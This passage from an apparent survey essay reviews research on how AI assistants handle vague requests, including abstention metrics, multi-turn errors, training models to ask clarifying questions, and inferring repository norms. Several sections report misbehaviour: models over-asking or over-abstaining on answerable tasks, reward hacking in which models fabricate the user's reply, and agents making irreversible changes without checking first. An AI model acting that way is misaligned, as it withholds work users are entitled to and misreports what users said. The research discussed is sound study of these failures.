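This example also shows why a "hallucination rate" means little without its definition. The guesser gave wrong answers to 30% of all questions. But because it never abstained, it gave wrong answers to 100% of the questions it didn't get right. Tests that count abstentions can report either figure. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs a third figure, the share of given answers that are right, which is 70% for the guesser and 100% for the cautious assistant.

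Like the decision rule, a penalty helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. The results from Baan and colleagues suggest how far models had to go. When Qwen3-14B saw its own ten answers and chose to answer directly, its ordinary answer was right 68.5% of the time. At t = 0.75, those questions would have lost it about a quarter of a point each, even though they were the ones it had judged safe. (Some of these errors came from answering a different reading of the question, and nobody had told the model about a penalty.)

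Allowing a model to abstain isn't enough either. Offering the three options without the ten answers raised accuracy by about 4 points on average, compared with 18 for the best version of the full method. With the options alone, the choices of Qwen3-14B and Gemini also weren't clearly related to how much their answers varied. But this is evidence about instructions, while Kalai and colleagues want developers to change what they reward, which could have a larger effect.

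A single threshold also doesn't suit every user. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may be glad of a guess that has a 60% chance of being right, whereas a nurse checking a dose would rather get no answer. Stating the threshold in the instructions partly solves this, but ordinary users don't state one. Often the most useful reply is "I think it was Clayton, but I'm not sure", and a test that sorts replies into only answers and abstentions has no category for it.

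The argument is less useful when the request is unclear. Suppose an assistant knows both the net and the gross figure but not which one the worker wants. Abstaining would be a poor response, because one question would settle the matter. Yet in a test with no user to reply, asking it scores zero, the same as "I don't know". Penalising errors would stop a model from guessing which figure the worker meant, but the model would learn to ask only if the test also let it benefit from her answer.

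### How an early guess persists

Correcting a model's wrong guess in the next message works less well than one would expect, because the guess remains in the model's input. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2026) tested this by splitting complete instructions into small pieces.

One of their tasks is a school maths problem. A user says his friend Josh has sold his house and asks how much profit Josh made. The user then reveals, one at a time, that Josh paid $80,000 for the house, spent $50,000 on repairs, and saw its value rise by 150%. The value rose by $120,000, so the profit after repairs is $70,000. An assistant that answers "$120,000" before it has heard about the repairs has silently assumed that there were none.

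The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing code, database queries, tool calls, maths, table captions, and summaries. A simulated user revealed at most one detail per message, choosing the relevant one if the assistant asked a question. Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times. In a second condition, the model got the complete instruction at once. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the models on three of the tasks.

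| Model | Code, all at once | Code, piece by piece | Database, all at once | Database, piece by piece | Maths, all at once | Maths, piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 22 | 64 | 26 | 64 | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 | 66 | 94 | 35 | 85 | 70 |
| o3 | 86 | 53 | 92 | 35 | 82 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99 | 71 | 92 | 32 | 96 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 73 | 93 | 46 | 92 | 71 |
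| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 68 | 97 | 44 | 90 | 64 |

The other nine were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, OLMo 2 13B, Phi-4 and Command A. Scores fell by 39% on average across all models and tasks. Models that received all the pieces as one list kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

Laban and colleagues separated two possible causes by comparing a model's ten attempts at the same instruction. Its 90th-percentile score (a good run) fell by only about 16%, while the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score (a bad run) more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

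Guessing early seems to explain much of this. Models proposed complete solutions before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. The solutions grew longer as the models patched them. The models also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with the user's requirements.

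In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o, splitting an instruction into just two messages widened the gap between good and bad runs from 19 points to 49. Reducing the randomness in the models' output didn't solve the problem. Warning the models that details would arrive bit by bit improved scores by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier details in every message helped more, by 15–20%, but still left the models short of their original scores.

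The researchers think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user never misunderstood anything or gave up. Their scoring was also generous, since it counted the best of several attempts. But in other ways the test was harder than ordinary use. An assistant that asked for all the details at once still received only one, which limited how much good questions could help. The simulated user's job was also to supply the next detail, whereas a real user who sees "$120,000" may immediately say it is wrong.

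All 15 models predate GPT-5, so the size of the drop may be different for newer models. The researchers' advice is still easy to follow. If a conversation has gone wrong, users should put all their requirements in one message and start a new conversation, where the assistant can't see its earlier guesses.

### How often it happens in use

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026, not including Claude Code. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions, a Claude model answered them for each conversation, and Anthropic shared only totals and summaries with them.

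People's requests were mostly vague. On a six-point scale of precision, the most common rating was 2, which means a general direction without much detail. The classifier found some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in 49.7% of conversations. It then described the main cause:

| Main cause of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
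| A vague request that Claude then misread | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Something Claude couldn't do | 28.5% | 14.2% |
| A vague request alone | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Hallucination | 8.3% | 4.1% |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 49.7%. Vague requests were a factor in about 30% of all conversations, and hallucination was the main cause of friction in about 4%. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations each working day would have about two a week in which hallucination was the main cause of friction.

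The true rate of hallucination is probably higher, because a user who believes a false statement doesn't object to it, so the conversation contains no friction to classify. Users notice more easily when the assistant has misread their request. The office worker knows at once that she didn't want gross revenue, but she can't tell that a net figure is wrong unless she checks the accounts.

The labels are also uncertain. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared the classifier's answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Agreement started at 56%, and they revised the questions' wording until it reached 100% on those same ten. They couldn't read any of the Claude conversations to check the final labels. Anthropic (2026), which describes this and two other outside studies, reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories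 on Claude's data. It doesn't identify those questions, so the small differences between causes are less reliable than the large ones.

Most users tried to resolve the friction. In about half of the conversations with friction, they corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied the missing information, and the classifier rated 62% of those conversations as ending productively. Correcting a factual error led to a productive outcome 77% of the time, while rewording the request was less reliable. Fewer than 1% of users started over, as Laban and colleagues recommend, though the data can't show how many did so by opening a new chat.

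These corrections depend on the user noticing the mistake. A stated assumption is enough for her to catch a misreading, but she needs to know the source of a fact to check it. An assistant that writes "net revenue, from the final accounts in the finance folder" has given her both, and she can open the file before Dana gets the email.

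## Training assistants to ask

Training can unintentionally discourage an assistant from asking questions. In preference training, people rate a model's answers by comparing replies to the same message. For the office worker's request, a rater might compare a finished email to Dana that gives the net figure with the question "Net or gross?" The email looks like completed work. The question helps only after the worker has answered and the assistant has written a better email, and the rater sees neither step.

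Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants so rarely ask.

### Evidence for the cause

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared versions of a model before and after preference training. They took 100 recorded conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, and had models write each of the supporter's messages from the same starting point. The table shows how many messages contained a follow-up question, which seeks more detail, or a clarifying question, which checks what the other person meant.

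| Who wrote the supporter's messages | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral before preference training | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt meant to close the gap | 42.3% | 1.2% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes this behaviour. Follow-up questions became rarer after the training, although the margins of error overlap. Clarifying questions did not become rarer, but the model asked so few beforehand that preference training could not have removed many.

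*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits the explanation better. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is finished code that also deletes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about such choices first. A language model rating the two for helpfulness preferred the code, even though it was wrong. This is only one example, and the rater wasn't a person.

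### Crediting a question with its result

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to delay the rating until the user has replied and the assistant has answered. People could do the rating, but the researchers used simulated users:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Simulated users reply to each question. Each user wants one of the answers that human annotators had accepted for the request.
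3. A model uses each reply to write a final answer.
4. Each question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, and it wins ties.
5. The model trains on pairs of these responses, which makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely. This last step is called direct preference optimization (DPO).

Suppose half the users who ask when the first Harry Potter film came out mean the premiere and half mean the general release. Answering "16 November" satisfies half of them. Asking "Premiere or general release?" satisfies all of them if the model then gives the right dates, so the method favors asking. But if the model can give only one of the dates correctly, asking also satisfies half, and the method favors the direct answer when the two are tied. The method therefore discourages questions that wouldn't improve the model's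 answers.

The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 questions from *AmbigQA*. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the models' answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitates examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by a reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
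| Always asks, questions ranked by their results | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, imitates examples | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, responses ranked by their results | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

A reward model predicts which reply a rater would prefer. The one used here was trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, yet ranking questions with it barely helped two of the three models. Ranking questions by their results improved all three by 5 to 7 points. So ratings of single replies seem to be a poor guide to which question to ask. This doesn't show that such ratings make models ask less often, because the models in this experiment always asked.

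Models that always asked a clarifying question also scored higher than those that could choose whether to ask, even on questions with only one answer. Zhang and colleagues think clarifying questions can help a model find the correct answer in general. However, the simulated user had access to the intended answer, so its replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers threw out any that gave the answer away.

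The training did little to teach models which questions were ambiguous. Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions, and its choices matched the annotators' labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was somewhat better at recognising when a question was clear and its own direct answer was correct (61.9% against 55.4%).

### Looking several turns ahead

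CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a program simulates how the conversation might continue and scores the result:

R = S − min(λT, 1) + J

S measures how well the conversation achieved the user's goal, and J is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. T is the amount of text the user had to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for that text. The reply's reward is the average R over the simulated continuations, so a question can earn a high reward even if it achieves nothing immediately. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and computation.

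They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with GPT-4o-mini as the user.

| Model | Documents, similarity to target | Code, tests passed | Maths, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Same model, instructed to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the instructed model. In maths, this means four more correct answers per hundred problems. They also report a 46.3% improvement in interactivity, but a language model judged that too, and the training had rewarded a similar rating.

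The most useful evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the three models. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than those of the original model and took 10.4% less time. They took 15.6% less time than users of the instructed model. One user of the instructed model complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, which probably made questions less annoying than they would be to someone who wants a quick answer.

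### Separating when to ask from what to ask

A model can ask at the right moment and still ask a useless question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a model separately for choosing when to ask and for asking a useful question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when a table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. After training with their method, CIGAsk, the model asks which period the user means and gives the right figure.

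The method rewards the content of a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. If the reply raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the reward is 0.3 times that, or about 0.42. If the reply merely repeats the request, the reward is almost zero. The copy stays fixed so that the measure doesn't shift as the model learns.

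The method adds 0.3 to the reward when the assistant asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 when the assistant fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus beyond the reward for a correct answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial tables.

| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
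|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitates examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for decisions | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for content | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Each reward clearly helped, though the researchers trained each version only once. The 26% in the last row is a bigger problem than it looks because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 220 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

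### Training agents to ask for help

Trinh and colleagues tested whether training could improve the questions an agent asks on HiL-Bench. Their target was Ask-F1, which combines the relevance of the questions with the share of blockers they resolve. Because Ask-F1 gives only one score per task, they split it into rewards that the agent receives as it works. The agent gains 0.3 for a question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker. At the end, it also receives the share of blockers it found, such as 0.75 for three out of four.

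Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 programming tasks and 120 database tasks, and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. After training, its questions were more relevant and resolved more blockers, and it passed more tasks. Training on either kind of task also improved its questions on the other kind, though by less than training on the same kind did. The researchers show the size of these gains only in a chart. With 30 test tasks of each kind, each task accounts for more than 3 percentage points, so small differences would be unreliable.

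This reward encourages agents to ask even when a question will probably not find a blocker. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a question that finds none subtracts 0.1. If p is the chance of finding one, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. That suits tasks in which every blocker prevents success. The reward also improves on Ask-F1 by distinguishing the two agents in the earlier example, which had the same Ask-F1. The agent that resolved all four blockers with eight questions receives 1.8, while the one that resolved two blockers with two questions receives 1.1.

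Trinh and colleagues interpret the transfer between programming and databases as evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That is plausible, since its questions became more relevant as well as more frequent. But both kinds of task contain planted blockers and give the model the same tool for asking about them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when nothing important was missing.

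### Training only the choice

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) train only the choice between asking and answering, and leave the model that writes the words unchanged. They test this on shopping conversations, where a customer might ask, "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view. The assistant has a list of the items the customer could mean and may ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position. It gains 1 point for a right answer, and loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question it asks.

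The BACE method tracks which items still fit the customer's replies and how many questions the assistant has asked. At each turn, a language model with frozen weights writes one possible question and one possible answer. A small action chooser estimates the eventual reward of each and picks the one with the higher estimate. If three jackets remain, guessing gives an average reward of −0.33, while a question that identifies the right jacket leads to a total reward of 0.9, so the chooser should ask.

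The frozen model had learned by imitating an ideal questioner, a program that is given the item and always asks about the feature that best narrows the list. Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared BACE with this imitation model and with two reinforcement-learning methods that start from it, GRPO and ArCHer. GRPO runs several complete conversations for each request and compares their total rewards. It gives every step in a conversation the same credit, so it can reward a pointless question because another question in the conversation was useful. ArCHer estimates the value of each message separately, as BACE does, but also keeps training the model that writes the messages.

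The table gives results for 2,483 test conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model. The last two columns show how often a method found the right item after exactly as many questions as the ideal questioner asked.

| Method | Average reward | Right item | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 78.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 99.0% | 85.9% | 47.9% |
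| GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

BACE did much better than GRPO and ArCHer on requests that needed several questions, which the other two methods tended to answer too early. In one of GRPO's five training runs, the model nearly stopped asking second questions. BACE's results were almost identical across five runs, but it took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.5 for GRPO and 5 for ArCHer.

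BACE's advantage over imitation is small. In the 48 hardest conversations, it found the right item after the ideal number of questions 27 times, compared with 23 for imitation. BACE also relies on the imitation model to write its questions, so it still needs an ideal questioner to learn from.

More than 99% of BACE's decisions follow a rule a programmer could have written by hand, which is to ask while more than one item remains. This rule worked because the list of items contained only one item when a request was clear, so its length showed whether to ask. The office assistant has no such list for "revenue" and would have to think of both net and gross itself.

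### What the rewards can get wrong

Rewards that encourage questions also tend to produce needless ones. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM on programming and then tested it on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. In ProactiveBench, a model trained with a reward that never favoured guessing over asking kept making requests and rarely answered.

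The same problem affects abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained without a penalty for needless abstention handled unanswerable questions best but got far fewer of the answerable ones right. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) uses a different safeguard. It gives credit for good questions only if the final answer is correct, and its reward includes a term for efficiency.

A model may also learn to ask questions that work only on its simulated user. Zhang and colleagues used one simulator for training and another for testing to reduce this risk. Li and colleagues got similar results with a different simulated user for CIGAsk, but note that the new user still cooperated and answered accurately. Training with such users does little to teach a model that people may be unable to answer, or may have answered already. Some of CollabLLM's human users complained that it asked them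 to repeat information.

Sometimes a model learns to produce something that only looks like a question. Without the reward for decisions, the share of failed questions in CIGAsk roughly doubled. In many of them, the model made up the user's reply or restated the request. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that needed penalties during training for clinical counselling, including asking several questions at once and wrapping a simple question in hypotheticals and metaphors. A penalty that works for one group may be wrong for another, because combining questions can save an office worker time but overwhelm someone in distress.

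Users also differ in how much a question burdens them, but most of these rewards apply the same penalty for everyone. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's test, a right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, and each question deducts 0.1 points. A model that learned this trade-off perfectly would ask a question that settles the matter whenever it was less than 95% sure. That is close to the threshold of about 93% for the final email to Dana. But the threshold is only 60% for a draft in which the worker will catch any mistake and lose only 5 minutes, so a model that was 80% sure would interrupt the worker when it should guess.

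One solution is to train a model to ask more or less depending on a stated penalty per question. SGP, a 2025 method by Berant and colleagues, does this, and Li and colleagues compare it with CIGAsk. A developer could then use one model for both a patient supervisor and a busy executive, but someone would still have to choose the penalty for each of them.

### Training compared with instructions

Instructing a model to ask questions takes fewer resources than training it to, and a developer can change the instructions for each task. Prompting gave CollabLLM's underlying model part of the benefit of training, including more than half of the improvement on documents. But the small or older models in these experiments were bad at judging when to ask. Shaikh and colleagues' prompt made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions in 42% of messages, compared with 28% for people, but its clarifying questions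 were no more likely to appear where people had asked theirs than elsewhere. When told to decide for itself whether to ask, Qwen2.5-7B sought clarification of clear financial questions more often than of ambiguous ones.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy found the same weakness. Of the five instructed strategies they tried, the best was to ask one question every time and then answer. It averaged a reward of 0.684, against 0.938 for imitation, partly because it asked a needless question whenever the request was clear. *CLAM* (2022) had found that prompting a model to ask every time could take the conversation off topic and make the model's answers less accurate. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) reports that some prompts make conversations more efficient while others help models work out what users want.

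Stronger models may need less training. In *HiL-Dynamics*, new instructions and a tool for asking questions were enough for Codex to pass far more tasks, though they helped Claude Code much less. Trinh and colleagues did not report how much their 32B model would have improved with better instructions alone, so it is unclear how much of its gain required training.

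## Inferring implicit task norms from files and context

Training an assistant to ask questions doesn't help with a norm it never thinks to ask about. But many norms leave traces in files, as the finance team's norm does in its old emails. An assistant that reads those emails still has to work out what the rule covers.

### Requirements an agent could discover

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built *Implicit Intelligence*, a set of 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, to test whether agents find such requirements. Each request sounds simple, but the phone contains information that changes what a good response would be.

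| Type of requirement | Scenarios | Request | What the user leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated goal | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb, during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts may still need to get through |
| Irreversible harm | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward a project's emails to a new vendor | Remove the internal remarks about pricing |
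| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls with a grandmother | The user has impaired vision and needs larger text and voice guidance |

A text file describes each scenario's apps and settings, what the agent can do with them, and how they affect one another. The agent sees the request and the apps but not the rules that connect them, and it can't ask the user anything. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone and reports the result of each action. GPT-5.2 then checks the run against usually three to five yes-or-no criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

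In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides the obvious step of connecting the AirPods, the agent should switch to mono, because stereo sends different sound to each ear, and centre the phone's balance, which is set far to the right. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent then has to start it again.

Some criteria concern how the agent got its result. One requires it to check the backup before deleting any file, so an agent that deleted only backed-up files but didn't check first would fail. The table shows the share of scenarios passed by each of eight of the 16 models.

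| Model | All | Unstated goal | Irreversible harm | Privacy | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 21% | 20% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 41% | 48% | 44% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21% | 16% | 30% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 24% | 39% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48% | 51% | 48% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 30% | 50% | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 46% | 36% | 30% | 39% |
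| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27% | 31% | 32% | 22% | 18% |

GPT-5.2-pro had the best score, 48.3%. It met 73% of the criteria in an average scenario, so many of its failures were partial. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that this ability doesn't always improve with each new version.

The scores don't measure how often agents miss such requirements in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter repeatedly revised scenarios to make leading models fail. They then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed perfectly. The models also all predate 2026. Although two experts checked that people would share each expectation, some are debatable. For example, a patient who turns on Do Not Disturb at the doctor's may want no calls at all.

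To see why agents failed, the researchers examined 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have found what it needed. Agents often acted before looking at the calendar or the current settings. They also turned on a main feature but missed the settings it depended on, or made a permanent change without checking whether the user wanted only a temporary one. Longer reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 points and left the other models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. That makes sense if the main problem was that agents didn't look, since reasoning can't reveal a setting the agent hasn't read.

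### Norms in software projects

Software projects make it easier to check whether an agent followed a norm, because the agent can read the project's files and a program can often test whether a finished change complies. Programmers usually propose a change by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Maintainers expect more from a pull request than working code.

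*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* gives an example from Jinja, a Python tool for filling in templates such as web pages. Qwen 3.5 Flash had to add an option to one of Jinja's functions. Its change passed all 171 functional checks, and the model also wrote tests and updated the function's description. But it didn't add an entry to the changelog, the list of changes in each release. Jinja's contribution guide requires one, though the task description didn't mention it.

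In a second example, the norm appears only in the code. Tiktoken splits text into the short pieces that language models take as input. Its encoder can't handle certain malformed characters, so the existing function catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process text in chunks. It kept the repair where the task told it to, but its new code called the encoder without the repair. All 18 functional checks passed, though malformed text would still cause an error in the new code.

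### How RepoNorm finds norms

RepoNorm, the method introduced in the same work, collects a project's norms before an agent starts on any task. For each norm, it records the behaviour, material, condition and any exception.

The program starts with the project's written guidance, including contribution guides, configuration files and the scripts that run automatic checks. A language model turns each instruction into a candidate norm. From "For new tests, use pytest", the model would record using pytest (a testing tool) as the behaviour, the files in the tests folder as the material, adding a new test as the condition, and no exception. The program confirms that the quoted words appear in the source, and a separate model call checks that the norm claims no more than they support. A norm that also required pytest for existing tests would fail this second check, even if the quotation were accurate.

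Finding norms in code takes more steps, because any regularity could be a coincidence. Jinja has small functions called filters, including *first*, which returns the first item of a list, and *random*, which returns a random one. RepoNorm works out what a filter should do with an empty list as follows:

1. A model reads the code in small units and notes what each does. Both *first* and *random* return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty.
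2. A model proposes a norm: every filter that turns a list into a single value does this.
3. The program lists all the functions in the file and selects all or a sample of them for inspection. The filters *first*, *last*, *random*, *min* and *max* support the norm. But *sum* returns zero for an empty list and *join* returns an empty piece of text, so they are counterexamples.
4. A model narrows the norm to filters that pick an item out of the list, and the program checks it again. Neither *sum* nor *join* does this, so the narrower norm holds.

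RepoNorm also checks whether the supporting cases are independent. *Min* and *max* share code, so their agreement counts as one observation. Similarly, two colleagues who copy the controller because they use the same email template are weaker evidence than two who each type in her address.

The office assistant could use the same approach. After reading two old emails, it might conclude that the team copies the controller on everything it sends to Dana. Finding that the team left the controller off emails to Dana about lunch would count against this. If the team also copied the controller when sending figures to other people, that would suggest the rule depends on the figures. But if the mailbox contains no drafts, the assistant can't learn from it whether drafts are an exception.

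Candidates from documents and code then go through a final check. The model that judges them receives the evidence but not the earlier stage's overall conclusion, which it might otherwise simply repeat. If a specific question remains, RepoNorm can search the project's history. For the Jinja norm, it could find that programmers kept the "undefined" value when they moved a second version of the filters into the same file. History alone can't settle the question, presumably because a project may have abandoned an old habit. RepoNorm accepts a norm if current evidence supports it and no important doubt remains, rejects it if current evidence contradicts it, and otherwise sets it aside for review.

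The agent receives the accepted norms as text files organised by folder, with the evidence for each norm. Labels show whether the project requires each behaviour, recommends it, or only seems to practise it.

### What the extra guidance changed

The researchers tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six small Python projects. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, they listed 160 norms and wrote automatic checks for them. On average, about 8.5 norms applied to each task. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, the changelog and style, while behavioural norms cover how the software runs and works with other code. The table compares three models without added guidance and with RepoNorm's files.

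| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash, without | with | Qwen 3.5 Flash, without | with | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All norms followed | 66% | 73% | 64% | 69% | 58% | 63% |
| Contribution norms followed | 34% | 49% | 32% | 43% | 25% | 33% |
| Behavioural norms followed | 96% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 88% | 90% |
| Norms the task didn't fully state | 52% | 61% | 50% | 56% | 43% | 50% |
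| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 60% | 69% | 45% | 52% | 31% | 36% |
| Tasks that also met every norm | 3% | 8% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

With added guidance, overall compliance rose by 7.42–10.77% and compliance with contribution norms by 31.64–45.44% in relative terms. The absolute gains were smaller. DeepSeek's 45% improvement on contribution norms was a rise from 34% to 49%, so it still missed about half of them. Compliance with behavioural norms had little room to improve, probably because code that breaks them often doesn't work.

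More tasks also passed their functional tests, but the gains weren't statistically significant. DeepSeek had the largest gain, from 72 tasks to 83. The values in the last row of the table are low partly because each task has so many norms. An agent with an independent 73% chance of following each of 8.5 norms would follow all of them only about 7% of the time.

The researchers also gave the models general documentation from CodeWiki, a program that generates explanations of how a project's code works. Two of the three models then passed about 7 percentage points more tasks, but compliance with norms barely changed. An agent can understand the code well and still not know that the maintainers want a changelog entry.

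RepoNorm's accepted files fully covered 22% of the 160 norms and at least partly covered 39%. In a sample of the accepted entries, 86% were correct in every detail. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol approve more of the doubtful candidates raised full coverage to 53% but lowered accuracy to 75%. The researchers didn't test this larger set on coding tasks, so it is unclear whether the benefit of the extra norms would have outweighed the harm from the extra errors.

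Agents that used the guidance also processed 34% more text and took 25% longer. Each model attempted each task only once per condition. All three models are small, so stronger ones may already follow more of these norms without the guidance. The automatic checks confirmed that an agent had changed the documentation but missed all 39 cases in which the researchers had deliberately made the documentation misleading.

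### Instruction files

Projects can also write their norms down for agents, usually in two text files called AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read when they start work. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2026. He found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

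The median project's instructions are 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and other files. Rules about code conventions appear in 74% of the projects with instruction files, and rules about building the software in 73%. The most common specific rule is to check the work before declaring it finished, and it appears in only half of these projects. An agent therefore can't assume that one project's rules apply in another.

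Projects differ, for example, on whether an agent should disclose AI involvement. Among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.5% forbid the agent to mention it, while 59 projects require it. For pull requests the balance is reversed, with 5.8% requiring disclosure and 1.9% forbidding it. An agent that always adds the same line about its involvement will therefore break some projects' rules.

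Most instructions (74.0%) come without a reason, which matters when a situation arises that the rule's author didn't foresee. If the worker's assistant has only the instruction to copy the controller on emails with figures, it will copy her on an email about her own salary review. If it also has the reason, that she needs to track which figures have left the team, it can infer that the rule wasn't meant for that email.

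The topic counts are rough because language models assigned the topics. A human reviewer who coded 60 statements agreed with the models 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule, but only 43–50% of the time on its topic.

### Whether instruction files help

The evidence that these files help is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that they don't significantly improve agents' performance on coding tasks, although agents mostly follow the instructions and do more testing and exploring as a result. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, summarises the same work as finding that the files lowered success and raised costs by over 20%. Both accounts can be true if the drop in success was too small to be reliable. Bakal also cites a study in which the files cut running time by 28%.

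How an agent receives its instructions may also matter, so *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares showing the agent the whole file with giving it a hint about where to look things up.

I think the files can be useful even without a clear improvement in performance. Benchmarks usually count a task as done when the code passes its tests, and the Jinja change would have passed with or without its changelog entry. A file could leave test results unchanged and still save a maintainer from asking for the entry. RepoNorm's results fit this, since its guidance clearly improved compliance while its effect on functional tests remained uncertain.

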